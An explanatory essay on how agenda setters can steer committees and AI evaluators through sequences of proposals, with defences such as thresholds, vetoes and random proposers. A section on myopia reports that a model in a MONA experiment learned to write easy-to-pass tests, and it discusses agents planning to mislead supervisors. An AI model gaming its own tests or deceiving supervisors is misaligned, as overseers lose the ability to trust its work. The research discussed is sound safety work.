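Now suppose two rounds remain and the default is still D. The setter proposes C. If the voters reject it, the setter will propose C again in the last round and they will accept it. If they accept it now, the setter will use the last round to replace it with B. The voters are therefore choosing between B and C, and voters 1 and 2 prefer B. If the default is already C, the setter proposes B. Rejecting B now leads to B in the last round, while accepting it leads to A, which voters 1 and 3 prefer to B.

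At the start, three rounds remain and the setter proposes C. Rejecting C would keep D in place with two rounds left and end in B, while accepting it would end in A. Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so C passes. The same two voters then pass B in the second round and A in the third.

The setter makes the same proposals as with myopic voters and gets the same result, but the voters have different reasons for their votes. Voter 1 likes C least but votes for it in the first round to avoid ending with B. With myopic voters, a different pair supports each proposal, whereas here voters 1 and 3 support all three, knowing what the final outcome will be.

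Voters 1 and 3 both prefer D to A, and together they could block every proposal. They don't because voter 3 would stop blocking in the last round to get C, its favorite. Voter 1 correctly expects this and ranks C last, so in the second round it would accept a path that ends at B instead. Voter 3 correctly expects that and ranks B last, so in the first round it would accept a path that ends at A.

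### The theorem behind the example

Ali and colleagues call a decision *manipulable* if every policy except the setter's favorite has an alternative that both the setter and a majority prefer. The example qualifies because the setter and a majority prefer C to D, B to C, and A to B.

Their main theorem covers m policies, where nobody is indifferent between any two of them. If there are at least m − 1 rounds, the setter gets its favorite policy whatever the default if and only if the decision is manipulable. This holds in every equilibrium where voters act as if their own vote decides the result. An equilibrium here is a set of strategies in which nobody could do better at any stage by acting differently.

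The proof uses a function φ, where φ(x) is the setter's favorite among x and the policies that beat x. With one round left, the outcome from default x is φ(x). In earlier rounds, if rejecting the current proposal would eventually lead to y, the voters will pass any proposal that leads to something a majority prefers to y, so the best outcome the setter can get is φ(y). Each extra round therefore applies φ once more. Whenever φ changes the outcome, the setter prefers the new one, so the outcome never returns to an earlier policy. After at most m − 1 steps, it reaches a policy that the setter cannot improve on with majority support. In a manipulable decision, the only such policy is the setter's favorite.

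### Where the condition holds

Decisions about money are the clearest case. Suppose three departments share $90, and the setter wants as much of it as possible. Each department cares only about its own share, and all amounts are in whole cents.

| | Department 1 | Department 2 | Department 3 | Setter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | $29.00 | $30.00 | $31.00 | $0 |
| Outcome with one round | $29.01 | $30.01 | $0 | $30.98 |
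| Outcome with two rounds | $29.02 | $0 | $0.01 | $60.97 |
| Outcome with three rounds | $0 | $0.01 | $0.02 | $89.97 |

In each row, the setter takes the largest remaining share and gives the other two departments an extra cent. In the first of three rounds, the departments know that rejecting the proposal leads to the third row and accepting it leads to the fourth. Departments 2 and 3, which started with $30 and $31, vote yes because each ends up a cent better off than it would if the proposal were rejected.

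Ali and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in any decision where the setter can attach payments to a policy, as long as no single voter has a veto. If a proposal needs q of n votes, n/(n − q) rounds, rounded up, are enough, so three rounds are enough under any rule that requires no more than a two-thirds majority. With nine voters, requiring eight votes raises the number from three rounds to nine, which slows the setter down but does not stop it.

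The condition also holds almost always when policies vary in three or more dimensions and each voter prefers policies closer to their own ideal. It holds if no four ideal points, counting the setter's, lie in one plane on any three of the dimensions. Even if all the voters want nearly the same thing and the setter wants something far away, the setter can move policy arbitrarily close to its ideal with enough rounds. This may take many rounds, though, so a cap on rounds may still protect a committee whose members largely agree.

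### Where it fails

When policy has one dimension, such as the size of a single budget, the setter can't improve on any policy between its own ideal and the median voter's. With two dimensions, the condition fails whenever the setter's ideal lies outside the area that the voters' ideal points enclose.

In the example of the town with three councillors, the setter wanted to cut both roads and schools by 4, which is outside the triangle formed by the councillors' ideals. Suppose the default is no change, which is councillor 1's ideal. No other policy is better for both the setter and two of the councillors, so sophisticated councillors will keep the default for any number of rounds. The setter could lead myopic councillors from there to the cuts. Looking ahead therefore protects the town here, but the setter could remove that protection by adding a third issue, such as parking fees, to the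 same decision. Ali and colleagues point out that this can benefit the setter even if the setter is already happy with the default on the added issue.

Being free to change the agenda can also hurt the setter. In the variation on the four-policy example where B beats all the other policies, a setter with real-time control can get only B from sophisticated voters. With a fixed agenda of A and then C, it could get A, because rejecting A would lead to C, which loses to A. Without the fixed agenda, the voters would reject A because they know the setter would then propose B instead of C.

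When a committee has a reliable Condorcet winner, sophisticated voters choose it from any agenda that includes it. This stability seems to make such a committee the safest kind, but Anesi and Yu (2025) argue in *No Way Out* that it lets someone other than the agenda setter exploit the committee. They consider a committee that makes the same kind of choice repeatedly and learns about each option only by trying it. Suppose a company would choose supplier 2 this month and supplier 1 in each of the next two months, but supplier 1 finds a way to force its own selection this month.

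If there is always a Condorcet winner, supplier 1's interference can't backfire. Supplier 2 was the Condorcet winner before any supplier was tried, and the committee has learned nothing new about supplier 2 or the other untried suppliers, so next month the committee must choose supplier 1 again or supplier 2. If it chooses supplier 2, it will then know what it would have known without the interference, and it will choose supplier 1 in the third month. Supplier 1 therefore gets at least the two months it would have had anyway. Without a Condorcet winner, the changed order of trials could lead the committee to choose a third supplier, and supplier 1 could lose by interfering.

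Anesi and Yu prove a general version and conclude that no such institution is immune to both kinds of manipulation. The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. An institution counts as open to capture if forcing a decision would never reduce, and would sometimes increase, how often it chooses the favored option. The theorem does not address how easily anyone could force that decision, and it does not show that having a Condorcet winner is bad.

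### Other procedures

Shepsle and Weingast's limit depends on the amendment procedure. Under the successive procedure, where the first proposal to pass ends the voting, a fixed agenda of A, B, C gets the setter A on the first vote. Sophisticated voters know that C would beat D, so they would pass B to avoid C, and therefore they pass A to avoid B. This is the committee version of Gustafsson's upfront money pump.

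Myopic voters would have accepted only C. Voter 1 likes C even less than A, but voters 2 and 3 like it more. So under this procedure sophisticated voters can adopt an outcome they all rank below the default, which myopic voters never do.

Ordeshook and Schwartz (1987), in *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, found that setters gain influence, even over strategic voters, when they can use every type of agenda that common parliamentary practice allows. Earlier work, which had suggested that strategic voting greatly reduces a setter's power, assumed amendment agendas. Real agendas often take other forms, notably in the United States Congress.

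Horan describes one such mixture, which Congress uses when it considers two incompatible amendments to a bill. Members vote on the first amendment and take up the second only if the first fails. They then choose between the resulting bill and existing law. The voting on amendments works like the successive procedure, and the final vote works like the amendment procedure. Horan also shows that no agenda with more than two options can treat them all alike, so a committee can't avoid the problem by finding a neutral order.

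The differences between these procedures matter much less once the setter has real-time control. Ali and colleagues prove that the amendment and successive procedures then lead sophisticated voters to the same outcome, as long as the number of rounds is the same. Their result relies on a known last round, and procedures without a deadline work differently.

### Promises about the next vote

A setter can also threaten decision-makers who look ahead. *A Carrot and Stick Approach to Agenda-Setting* (Dahm and Glazer, 2015) models three legislators who vote on two spending plans, one after the other. Each plan costs $1, which is raised by taxing the three legislators' districts equally. The setter has no vote but decides who gets the money.

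The setter proposes to keep the whole first dollar. It also lets the legislators know that the second dollar will be split equally between itself and two of them, and that anyone who votes no now will be left out if possible. If all three vote yes, each has a two-thirds chance of being included. Counting future money at full value, a legislator who expects the others to vote yes can compare:

- **Voting yes:** two taxes of 1/3 and a two-thirds chance of getting 1/3 back, for an expected loss of 4/9.
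- **Voting no:** the same two taxes and nothing back, for a loss of 2/3.

So all three vote for a plan that gives them nothing, even though they would have lost nothing by rejecting both plans. Myopic legislators would have rejected the first plan, because it costs each of them a third of a dollar and brings no benefit. The second plan could still split them, but the threat of it would not have influenced their vote on the first.

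The setter loses nothing by carrying out the threat, since it needs only two supporters for the second plan and any two will do. Dahm and Glazer show that the threat works even when the chance of exclusion is small, if a legislator expects the plan to pass anyway. They suggest this is how Joseph Cannon, Speaker of the House of Representatives from 1903 to 1911, could have had so much power while punishing opponents only occasionally.

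The setter's strategy is vulnerable because it relies on each legislator expecting the others to vote yes. If one legislator votes no and another realizes that its own vote will be decisive, the second does better by voting no too. To be sure of winning, the setter would have to offer each legislator a sixth of a dollar up front, which leaves it with half the first dollar. Voting in turn, instead of all at once, therefore helps the legislators. Requiring unanimity on the second plan helps more, because the setter then can't exclude anyone. A secret ballot may not be enough to protect them.

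An AI delegate that votes on many proposals from the same board could face similar pressure, for instance if the board hints that cooperative investors will get better terms later. A delegate that ignores the future would miss out if the hint were sincere and the terms generous, but the board also couldn't threaten it with worse terms later.

### What an AI voter would need to know

The calculation is easy. A program needs only the winner of every two-way vote and the setter's ranking to find φ for every policy, which it then applies once per round. So a decision model, which can't reason in writing, could still vote strategically if the surrounding software worked out the two final outcomes and asked the model to choose between them.

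Getting the inputs is harder. The number of rounds alone can reverse the right answer. Here is how sophisticated voters should vote when the setter proposes C against D:

| Rounds left, including this one | Result if C passes | Result if C fails | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | D | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | B | C | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | A | B | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 or more | A | A | No effect | No effect | No effect |

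Voter 3 should switch from yes to no and back to yes on the same question depending on how many votes will be held, which the ballot may not state. If it expects a second vote when the first is really the last, it will vote against its favorite policy.

A voter also needs to know whether the setter will keep to an announced agenda. Suppose the setter has announced C, B, A, and C has passed. If the setter keeps to this agenda, voter 3 should reject B, because C will then beat A in the last vote. If the setter can change the agenda, it will propose B again after a rejection, so voter 3 should accept B now to end with A. The announced agenda and the voting record are the same in both cases.

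Finally, a voter has to predict what the others will do, including whether they look ahead. Ali and colleagues leave open what happens when voters are only partly sophisticated, but the four-policy example gives one answer. Suppose the setter has real-time control and three rounds, some voters are myopic, and the setter and the other voters know which ones.

| Voters who look ahead | Outcome |
|---|---|
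| None | A |
| 1 alone, or 1 and 3 | A |
| 2 alone, or 1 and 2 | B |
| 3 alone, or 2 and 3 | C |
| All three | A |

If only voter 3 looks ahead, it can reject C in the first two rounds and accept it in the last, when no later proposal can replace it. Voter 1 is myopic and prefers D, so C can't pass without voter 3. In this case, voter 3's foresight keeps the setter from getting A. If voter 1 also looks ahead, it will cooperate with the setter to avoid C, and voter 3's foresight will no longer prevent A.

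If a committee's delegates all run on one model, probably either all of them will look ahead or none will, which puts the committee in the first or last row of the table. Upgrading all of them from myopic to sophisticated would not change the outcome here. This one example doesn't show that mixed committees are safer in general, but it does show that testing one delegate's foresight isn't enough to predict what a committee will do.

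There is little direct evidence on how well language models vote strategically. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, June 2026) presents a benchmark of 600 elections to measure this. Each election gives a model its own ranking, everyone else's ballots and the voting rule. A program then checks every ballot the model could have cast to determine whether the model missed a chance to get a better winner, found the best ballot, or voted insincerely for no benefit. The planned test covers four models with four kinds of instructions, including one that encourages strategy and one that appeals to civic duty, for 9,600 responses in all. The paper reports only calibration baselines and no results from language models.

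Even good scores on this benchmark would leave much of the agenda problem untested. The models see all the other ballots and vote once, so they don't have to guess anyone's preferences or predict what a setter will propose next. Fuad Ali's bargaining games from November included a setter, and his models voted sensibly on its offers, but those were final offers, on which myopic and sophisticated voters vote the same way. A useful test would give a model the same proposal with one, two and three rounds remaining and check whether its vote changes as it should.

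### Why some safety researchers prefer myopia

Some AI safety researchers see myopia as desirable. A system that plans many steps ahead can plan to mislead its supervisors, and has more reason to do so than one that considers only its current step.

In 2021 Adam Shimi and Evan Hubinger described LCDT, a decision theory meant to produce this kind of myopia. An agent following LCDT chooses as if its action could not influence any other agent's decisions, or those of its own later self. It would see no point in deceiving a supervisor, because it would not expect the deception to change what the supervisor does. But as a voter, it would also treat the setter's next proposal as independent of its own vote, which is the mistake that lets a setter with real-time control steer a voter easily.

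MONA, a training method that researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, takes a less extreme approach. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an early action for everything that follows from it, so a model can learn to set up a trick in one step and get rewarded for it in a later one. In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were easy to pass. MONA rewards each step only for its immediate result and for how promising it looks to an overseer. The overseer may consider the future, but a step earns no reward for later effects that the overseer didn't foresee.

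These proposals mainly concern agents that carry out long tasks, and an evaluator that can only answer yes or no has far fewer ways to cause harm. But foresight still makes its votes harder to audit. An auditor can check a myopic vote against the evaluator's stated preferences. Voter 1, however, votes for the policy it likes least because it has predicted how the setter and the other voters will react. To check that vote, the auditor would have to reconstruct the whole forecast, and a mistaken or dishonest vote could come with an equally plausible forecast.

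MONA's division of labor suggests a compromise. A person or ordinary software could write a forecast of where accepting and rejecting a proposal would each lead, and the evaluator could then choose between the two outcomes without planning ahead itself. The operator could inspect the forecast and later compare it with what happened. But anyone who can influence the forecast can steer the evaluator. An agenda setter might do this just by announcing an agenda it doesn't intend to follow.

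## Commitments by the evaluator and rules that bind the agenda setter

Even an evaluator with foresight can hold out for the cloud provider's better contract, which scores 90 instead of 41, only if it binds itself before the offers arrive.

The philosopher Edward McClennen called this *resolute choice*. A resolute agent adopts a plan and keeps to it, even when it would later prefer to deviate. In the money pump with repeated offers, where even an agent with foresight goes from A to A⁻, a resolute agent could plan to swap A for C and then refuse every later offer. When the setter offers B, the agent keeps C even though it prefers B.

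Critics object that the agent has no reason to keep to its plan once the last offer arrives, because there are no further offers to guard against and refusing B only deprives it of something it wants. This is less of a problem for software, because the operator can put the rule in code that the model can't change. A promise by the model itself is less reliable. Anthropic's AI shopkeeper, for example, brought back discount codes after saying it would drop them. Even with the rule in code, the operator still has to choose a plan, and with cyclic preferences no plan is best, because the agent always prefers some other attainable result to the one it planned for.

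The setter also has to know about the commitment. A provider that hasn't heard of it may keep offering 41, and the evaluator will be left with 40.

### Thresholds set in advance

The simplest commitment is an *acceptance threshold*, a score below which the evaluator refuses every offer. Suppose an assistant needs one supplier and receives three offers, one at a time. It can't go back to an offer it has refused. Each offer is equally likely to score anything from 0 to 100, and having no supplier scores 0. A myopic assistant takes the first offer, which scores 50 on average. Working backward gives better thresholds:

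- **Third offer:** accept anything. The expected score is 50.
- **Second offer:** accept only above 50. Half the time the offer qualifies and averages 75, and otherwise the assistant can expect 50 from the third. The expected score is 62.5.
- **First offer:** accept only above 62.5. The offer qualifies 37.5% of the time and averages 81.25, and otherwise the assistant can expect 62.5. The expected score is about 69.5.

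The gain of almost 20 points is what a shopping agent risks losing when it takes the first offer it receives.

These falling thresholds work only if the offers arrive by chance. A single setter who controls all three offers and knows the thresholds can make two worthless offers and then one that scores 1, which the assistant will accept. Against such a setter, the threshold should stay at 62.5 for all three offers. But if the offers arrive by chance, this constant threshold leaves the assistant with no supplier 24% of the time and lowers its expected score to about 61. The assistant therefore needs to know whether someone is choosing the offers strategically.

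Even a constant threshold has a weakness, because a setter who knows it will offer just enough to meet it. If the cloud customer announces a threshold of 85, the provider won't offer a contract that scores 90 when one that scores 85 is more profitable. If the threshold is higher than any contract the provider would profit from, the customer gets nothing. Keeping the threshold secret doesn't solve the problem either, because the provider won't improve its offers to meet a threshold it doesn't know about.

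Committing to a threshold can help an evaluator even against a final offer, when looking ahead is no use. In the school budget example, a voter with an ideal of 50 and a fallback of 20 would accept a budget of almost 80. If the voter had convincingly committed to reject anything above 55, the setter would have offered 55, which it prefers to 20. But the setter may commit first by announcing that it will offer 79 or nothing. If neither side then gives way, both end up with 20.

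A fixed plan also works badly when new information arrives. If every supplier's costs rise and the best available offer now scores 60, an assistant with a threshold of 62.5 will refuse every offer. But if the assistant may revise its threshold during the talks, the setter has a reason to feed it information that would lower it. A reasonable compromise is for the operator to revise thresholds only between negotiations, using evidence from sources the setter doesn't control.

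### Judging related proposals together

An evaluator can also commit to judging related proposals together. In the town that values the library at 2, the theatre at 6 and both together at −3, the evaluator would score all four combinations and choose the theatre alone. It would also approve the bridge with its access road, though it would reject either one alone. The order of the proposals no longer matters, because the evaluator decides on them all at once.

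The number of combinations doubles with each proposal, so ten proposals have 1,024 combinations and twenty have more than a million. The operator therefore has to judge which proposals affect one another. Requests also have to wait until there are enough to compare, which causes delay and lets a setter split related ones across batches. A gatekeeper for software permissions could guard against this splitting by including in every package the permissions it has already granted.

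The evaluator, not the setter, should decide which items are grouped together. When the setter bundles items, the evaluator must accept or reject the whole package, but an evaluator that scores every combination can approve part of it. Ali and colleagues describe a setter who can combine public projects and decide who pays for each. With enough rounds, the committee approves every project, including those that cost more than they are worth, and the voters bear all the costs. The setter only needs to be able to offer voters payments along the way, and doesn't have to pay any of them in the end.

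### A final vote against the original default

A third commitment is to compare whatever survives the proposals with the policy that was in force at the start. In the four-policy example, a final vote against D has these possible results:

| Policy that survives the proposals | Final vote | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | All three voters prefer D | D |
| B | Voters 1 and 3 prefer D | D |
| C | Voters 2 and 3 prefer C | C |

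The best the setter can get is C, its third choice. It proposes C and then stops. This holds for both myopic and sophisticated voters, and real-time control doesn't help the setter.

The rule prevents an outcome that everyone likes less than D, but it makes Voter 1 worse off. Voter 1 ranks C last and so prefers A, the outcome without the final vote.

A setter who wants to keep D can also misuse the rule if the voters are myopic. Suppose C has already passed. The setter proposes B, which passes with the support of voters 1 and 2 and then loses to D. Political scientists call B a *killer amendment* because its purpose is to make the whole proposal fail.

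Voters could prevent this by rejecting, in every round, anything they like less than D. C would still pass, but voters 1 and 3 would reject B, and all three would reject A. A majority prefers any policy adopted this way to D. However, the rule works only if voters keep to it. Voter 1 has to reject B and A even though it prefers both to C, and if it alone gives in, B passes.

The operator must also keep the same baseline throughout. Ali and colleagues note that their theorem on real-time control applies to a series of bills, each put to a final vote against the law then in force. One bill could replace D with C, a second C with B, and a third B with A. Each would pass its final vote, and the setter would get its first choice. To prevent this, the operator would have to put all three bills to a vote against D.

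For a single evaluator, a final comparison with the original default stops a money pump from ending at A⁻ and detects a large loss built up from thirty small ones. If the setter can shift any score by up to 3 points through presentation, the comparison also ensures that the final result is at most 6 points worse than the original default, however many rounds there are. But it adds no protection against a single final offer, which the evaluator already compares with the fallback. It also fails if the original default is no longer available, for instance because the old supplier has closed.

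### Giving every member a veto

The remaining defences restrict the agenda setter. If every change needs unanimous approval, the setter can't leave myopic members with consistent rankings worse off than when they started, because each change that passes is an improvement for every member. Ali and colleagues' result about dividing money also no longer applies once any voter has a veto.

Unanimity also blocks good changes. In the four-policy example, voter 1 likes D best and would block C, which the other two prefer. In Fuad Ali's bargaining games, unanimity protected the groups of AI agents from losses but usually left them with the fallback.

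van Elteren and Kleshnina (2026), in *How to Agree Without Agreeing*, model groups that decide by consensus, meaning that a proposal passes if nobody blocks it. Each member has a largest demand that it will let pass, and the smallest of these limits sets what the group can adopt, however many members are opposed. They also studied the meetings that govern Antarctica, where each country with decision-making rights can block a measure. In a sample of 366 papers submitted since 1991, 80% of proposals to revise existing arrangements led to an adopted measure at the same meeting, compared with 38% of proposals for new ones. In 2025, for example, the countries adopted a revised plan for one emperor penguin colony but still disagreed about special protection for the species.

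These figures fit the idea that vetoes favor whatever already exists. But new proposals may be more contentious in themselves, and the sample includes no meetings under majority rule. Countries also deferred new proposals, or agreed to them without a formal measure, more often than they recorded a failure to agree.

A veto protects its holder only if the holder is willing to use it. In one of van Elteren and Kleshnina's games, two members take turns making demands. A demand of x transfers x from the other member to the proposer, and a member that vetoes loses 0.5. A myopic member therefore accepts demands up to 0.5. A member that looks ahead, weighting the next round at 80% of the current one, may accept up to 0.9 because a veto would end all useful cooperation.

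That threat is credible only if the rules limit what members can propose after a veto. If they may propose anything, the next proposer does better by making a moderate demand than by carrying out the punishment. So a rule that narrows the setter's choices can weaken a veto, and a myopic evaluator may use its veto more readily than one that looks ahead.

### Choosing the proposer at random

Another approach is to keep any single party from controlling the agenda. *Voting with Random Proposers* (Gersbach and Valkanova, 2024) analyzes a procedure with a fixed number of rounds. In each round, a randomly drawn member proposes an alternative to the current default, and the winner of the last round takes effect.

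Suppose the members' ideal budgets are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the default is 20 and there are two rounds. A single setter with one final offer could get a budget of 80. Suppose also that the draw picks a member whose ideal is 80 to make the first proposal, and that each member's loss grows with the square of the distance between the budget and their ideal.

If this member proposes 80 and it passes, the second proposer can move the budget anywhere between 20 and 80, because the median member will accept any budget at least as close to 50 as 80 is. The final budget is then 80 with probability 20%, 20 with probability 20%, and otherwise equally likely to be anything in between. The first proposer's expected loss is 1,440. Proposing 50 guarantees a loss of 900, because 50 is the median member's ideal and no later proposal can beat it. So the first proposer chooses 50 to avoid the risk of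 a budget near 20.

Gersbach and Valkanova prove that two rounds are enough to reach the median member's ideal outcome if members' views are fairly symmetric, or if either the starting default or the first proposer is not extreme. For more lopsided views, within limits that the proof sets, the probability of reaching that outcome exceeds 96.8% after six rounds. AI voters could be myopic, since sincere and sophisticated voters choose the same winners, but the proposers could not, because a myopic proposer would ask for 80.

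The proof assumes that decisions lie along one dimension, that preferences are single-peaked with a distribution everyone knows, and that there are so many members that nobody is drawn twice. Gersbach and Valkanova expect a similar result in large but finite groups. They leave open what happens when majority preferences form a cycle, as in the four-policy example. A committee of AI delegates has another problem, because anyone who can register extra delegates can improve their chance of being drawn.

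The draw also has to be unpredictable. *Predictability and Power in Legislative Bargaining* (Ali, Bernheim and Fan, 2014) studies a different kind of bargaining and finds that the first proposer gets the entire surplus if members can rule out enough of the next round's possible proposers in advance. Software should therefore draw each proposer only after the previous vote.

### Making people choose between proposing and voting

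*Propose or Vote* (Gersbach, 2025) offers a procedure that needs only one vote. Each member first chooses to propose or to vote, and can't do both. If only one member proposes, that proposal takes effect. If two propose, the others choose between their proposals. If more than two propose, a random draw selects two of them. If nobody proposes, the ideal outcome of a randomly chosen member takes effect.

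Suppose five members have ideal budgets of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. In one equilibrium, only the median member proposes, and the group gets 50. If the member at 90 also proposed a higher budget, that member would give up their vote, and the members at 10 and 30 would outvote the one at 70, so 50 would still win.

With an even number of members, the procedure can produce extreme results. Gersbach gives an example with ideals of −4, −3, 3 and 4. If the two extreme members propose their own ideals, the two moderates split their votes, and a coin toss chooses between −4 and 4. This is an equilibrium because neither member on the negative side gains by deviating. If the member at −4 withdrew, 4 would win. If the member at −3 made a proposal, that member would lose the right to vote, which would make 4 more likely. The same reasoning applies to the members at 3 and 4.

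Gersbach proposes adding an artificial "AI voter" to make the number of voters odd, and voting repeatedly until one proposal remains. He proves that the median member's proposal is then the only equilibrium outcome, again for single-peaked preferences along one dimension. However, the artificial voter can't make proposals. If its ideal fell between −3 and 3 in the example, it would be the median, and nobody could make the median's proposal that the proof relies on. Whoever chose its ideal could also influence close votes.

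Members need foresight to decide whether to propose, but voting is simple once they have decided. An AI delegate that judges only the proposal in front of it would need other software to decide whether to propose.

### Comparing all the options at once

A *round-robin comparison* compares every option with every other, so neither the order of proposals nor the choice of default can decide the result. Xu and colleagues tested this as a remedy for AI judges whose rankings changed with the baseline model. Round-robin rankings matched a public ranking based on human votes more closely than fixed-baseline rankings did. One measure of agreement rose from 82.1% to 86.3% and another from 95.0% to 96.4%.

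The drawback is that the number of comparisons roughly quadruples when the number of options doubles. Xu and colleagues also developed a version that compares each new model mainly with others of similar strength. Adding a model to a ranking of 100 then takes about seven comparisons instead of 100, with almost the same accuracy.

Both judges in the study are now old models. With GPT-4-Turbo, showing each pair in both orders reduced preference loops by 17% to 44% compared with choosing the order at random. A checklist helped slightly. Asking the judge to reason step by step made it less sensitive to position but produced more loops, so an operator shouldn't assume that reasoning makes an evaluator more consistent.

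A round-robin comparison leaves the setter free to choose which options take part. In the four-policy example, suppose the committee adds up the votes each policy receives across all the comparisons. D wins. But the setter can add three copies of B, each slightly worse than B in a way that every voter notices:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes with the four original policies | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
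| Votes after adding three worse copies of B | 9 | 13 | 8 | 12 |

B now wins, although nobody has changed their view of the original policies and no copy could win. The operator would therefore have to remove near-duplicates before counting.

Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras tested how well different voting rules withstand the inconsistencies of AI voters in *Generative AI voting* (2024; journal version February 2026). The study covers US elections and a vote in the Swiss city of Aarau on how to spend a public budget. Six language models voted on behalf of real people, using information about each person's background and views.

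The models reproduced individual ballots in Aarau poorly, but some voting rules made the overall results much more reliable. The usual rule funds the most popular projects until the money runs out. Under *equal shares*, each voter controls an equal part of the budget, and a project wins if its supporters' shares can pay for it. The winners under equal shares and Phragmén's rule, another proportional method, matched the results from human ballots 69.9% of the time on average, 31.6% higher than under the usual rule. Equal shares selects more projects, which makes matches easier, and its advantage fell to 22.8% when Majumdar and colleagues compared equal numbers of winners.

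Results under equal shares were also 12.2% more consistent across ballot formats than those under the usual rule. People's choices under different formats agreed 97.1% of the time, compared with 71% to 76% for four of the models.

Majumdar and colleagues attribute this stability partly to cheap projects, which need few supporters and so tend to win whichever ballots are cast. An agenda setter might exploit this by splitting an expensive project into cheap pieces. But nobody in the study selected or rewrote projects to exploit the AI voters, so it supports equal shares as a defence against inconsistent voters but provides little evidence about manipulation.

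### Talks without a deadline

Diermeier and Fong (2007), in *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration*, show that letting the setter reopen a decision as often as it likes can reduce its power if the voters look ahead. In their example, three legislators divide $10 in whole dollars by majority vote. The first is the agenda setter, who also votes, and indifferent legislators vote yes. The default gives them $3, $3 and $4.

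If the setter can make only one proposal, it takes $7, leaves the second legislator with $3 and gives the third nothing. The second has no reason to object. But if the setter can almost certainly make another proposal later, the second legislator should reject that split, because the third would have nothing left to lose and could vote to give the setter the whole $10. To protect its own $3, the second legislator insists that the third also get $3, which leaves the setter with only $4.

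Myopic voters would not protect each other. Suppose each accepts a proposal only if it gives them more than the status quo. The setter first proposes $6 for itself, $4 for the second legislator and $0 for the third, which passes with the second's vote. It then proposes $9, $0 and $1, which passes with the third's vote. The setter ends up with $9, whereas far-sighted voters would limit it to $4 under the same rule.

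In *Bargaining over an endogenous agenda*, Anesi and Seidmann (2014) study negotiations that end when nobody can or will change the default. They cite the example of the European Union's Council of Ministers, which reaches more than 80% of its decisions without a final vote. In their model, an outcome lasts only if no winning group that includes a potential proposer would replace it with another lasting outcome.

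In the four-policy example, this leaves A and C as the only lasting policies. B does not last because the setter and voters 1 and 3 would replace it with A. C lasts because replacing it with B would lead to A, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Starting from D, far-sighted voters therefore accept C and stop there, but they end with A if there is a known limit of three rounds. Myopic voters end with A either way.

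Ali and colleagues conclude that a setter facing far-sighted voters gains from inventing an excuse for a deadline. Software can create a deadline by accident, for example by capping the number of model calls. Diermeier and Fong's result allows for a small chance that talks end after any round, so a random stopping rule might control costs without giving the setter a known last round to plan around.

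These results have limits. Diermeier and Fong's result depends on money coming in indivisible units and further proposals being nearly certain. They also mention other equilibria in which the setter randomizes its proposals and eventually gets what it wants. These equilibria disappear if the legislature must first vote on whether to take up an issue. Anesi and Seidmann's model has no equilibrium without randomization in the standard three-option majority cycle. Anesi and Seidmann also show that a winning group can change the default and leave all its members worse off.

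### Which defences work against which mechanisms

In the table, "proved" means a proof holds under the assumptions described with each defence, and "tested" means researchers have tried the defence on AI systems. "Argued" means only informal reasoning supports the defence, and a dash means the defence offers no established protection. The table also includes looking ahead and instructions to ignore endorsements, for comparison.

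| Defence | Preference cycles | Interacting proposals | Vote sequences | Final offers | Presentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking ahead | Proved to fail if the setter can repeat offers | Argued, if later proposals are predictable | Proved to limit fixed agendas, but often fails against real-time control | – | – |
| A plan or threshold fixed in advance | Argued | Argued | – | Proved, if the setter believes it | – |
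| Packages chosen by the evaluator | – | Proved, if it scores every combination correctly | – | – | – |
| Comparison with the original default | Proved to prevent a net loss | Proved to prevent a net loss | Proved to prevent a result that loses to the original default | – | Argued: limits the total loss |
| Unanimity | – | – | Proved for members with consistent rankings | Tested: prevents losses, but few agreements | – |
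| Random proposers | – | – | Proved in one dimension | Proved in one dimension, with at least two rounds | – |
| Propose or Vote | – | – | Proved in one dimension | Proved in one dimension | – |
| Round-robin comparison | Tested: more reliable rankings | – | Argued: removes the power of order, but not of choosing the options | – | Tested: showing both orders reduces loops for a stronger judge |
| Equal shares and Phragmén's rule | – | – | – | – | Tested: equal shares depends less on ballot format |
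| No deadline | – | – | Proved for far-sighted voters only | Proved for far-sighted voters dividing indivisible units | – |
| Instructions to ignore endorsements | – | – | – | – | Tested: nearly removes the effect of expert labels |
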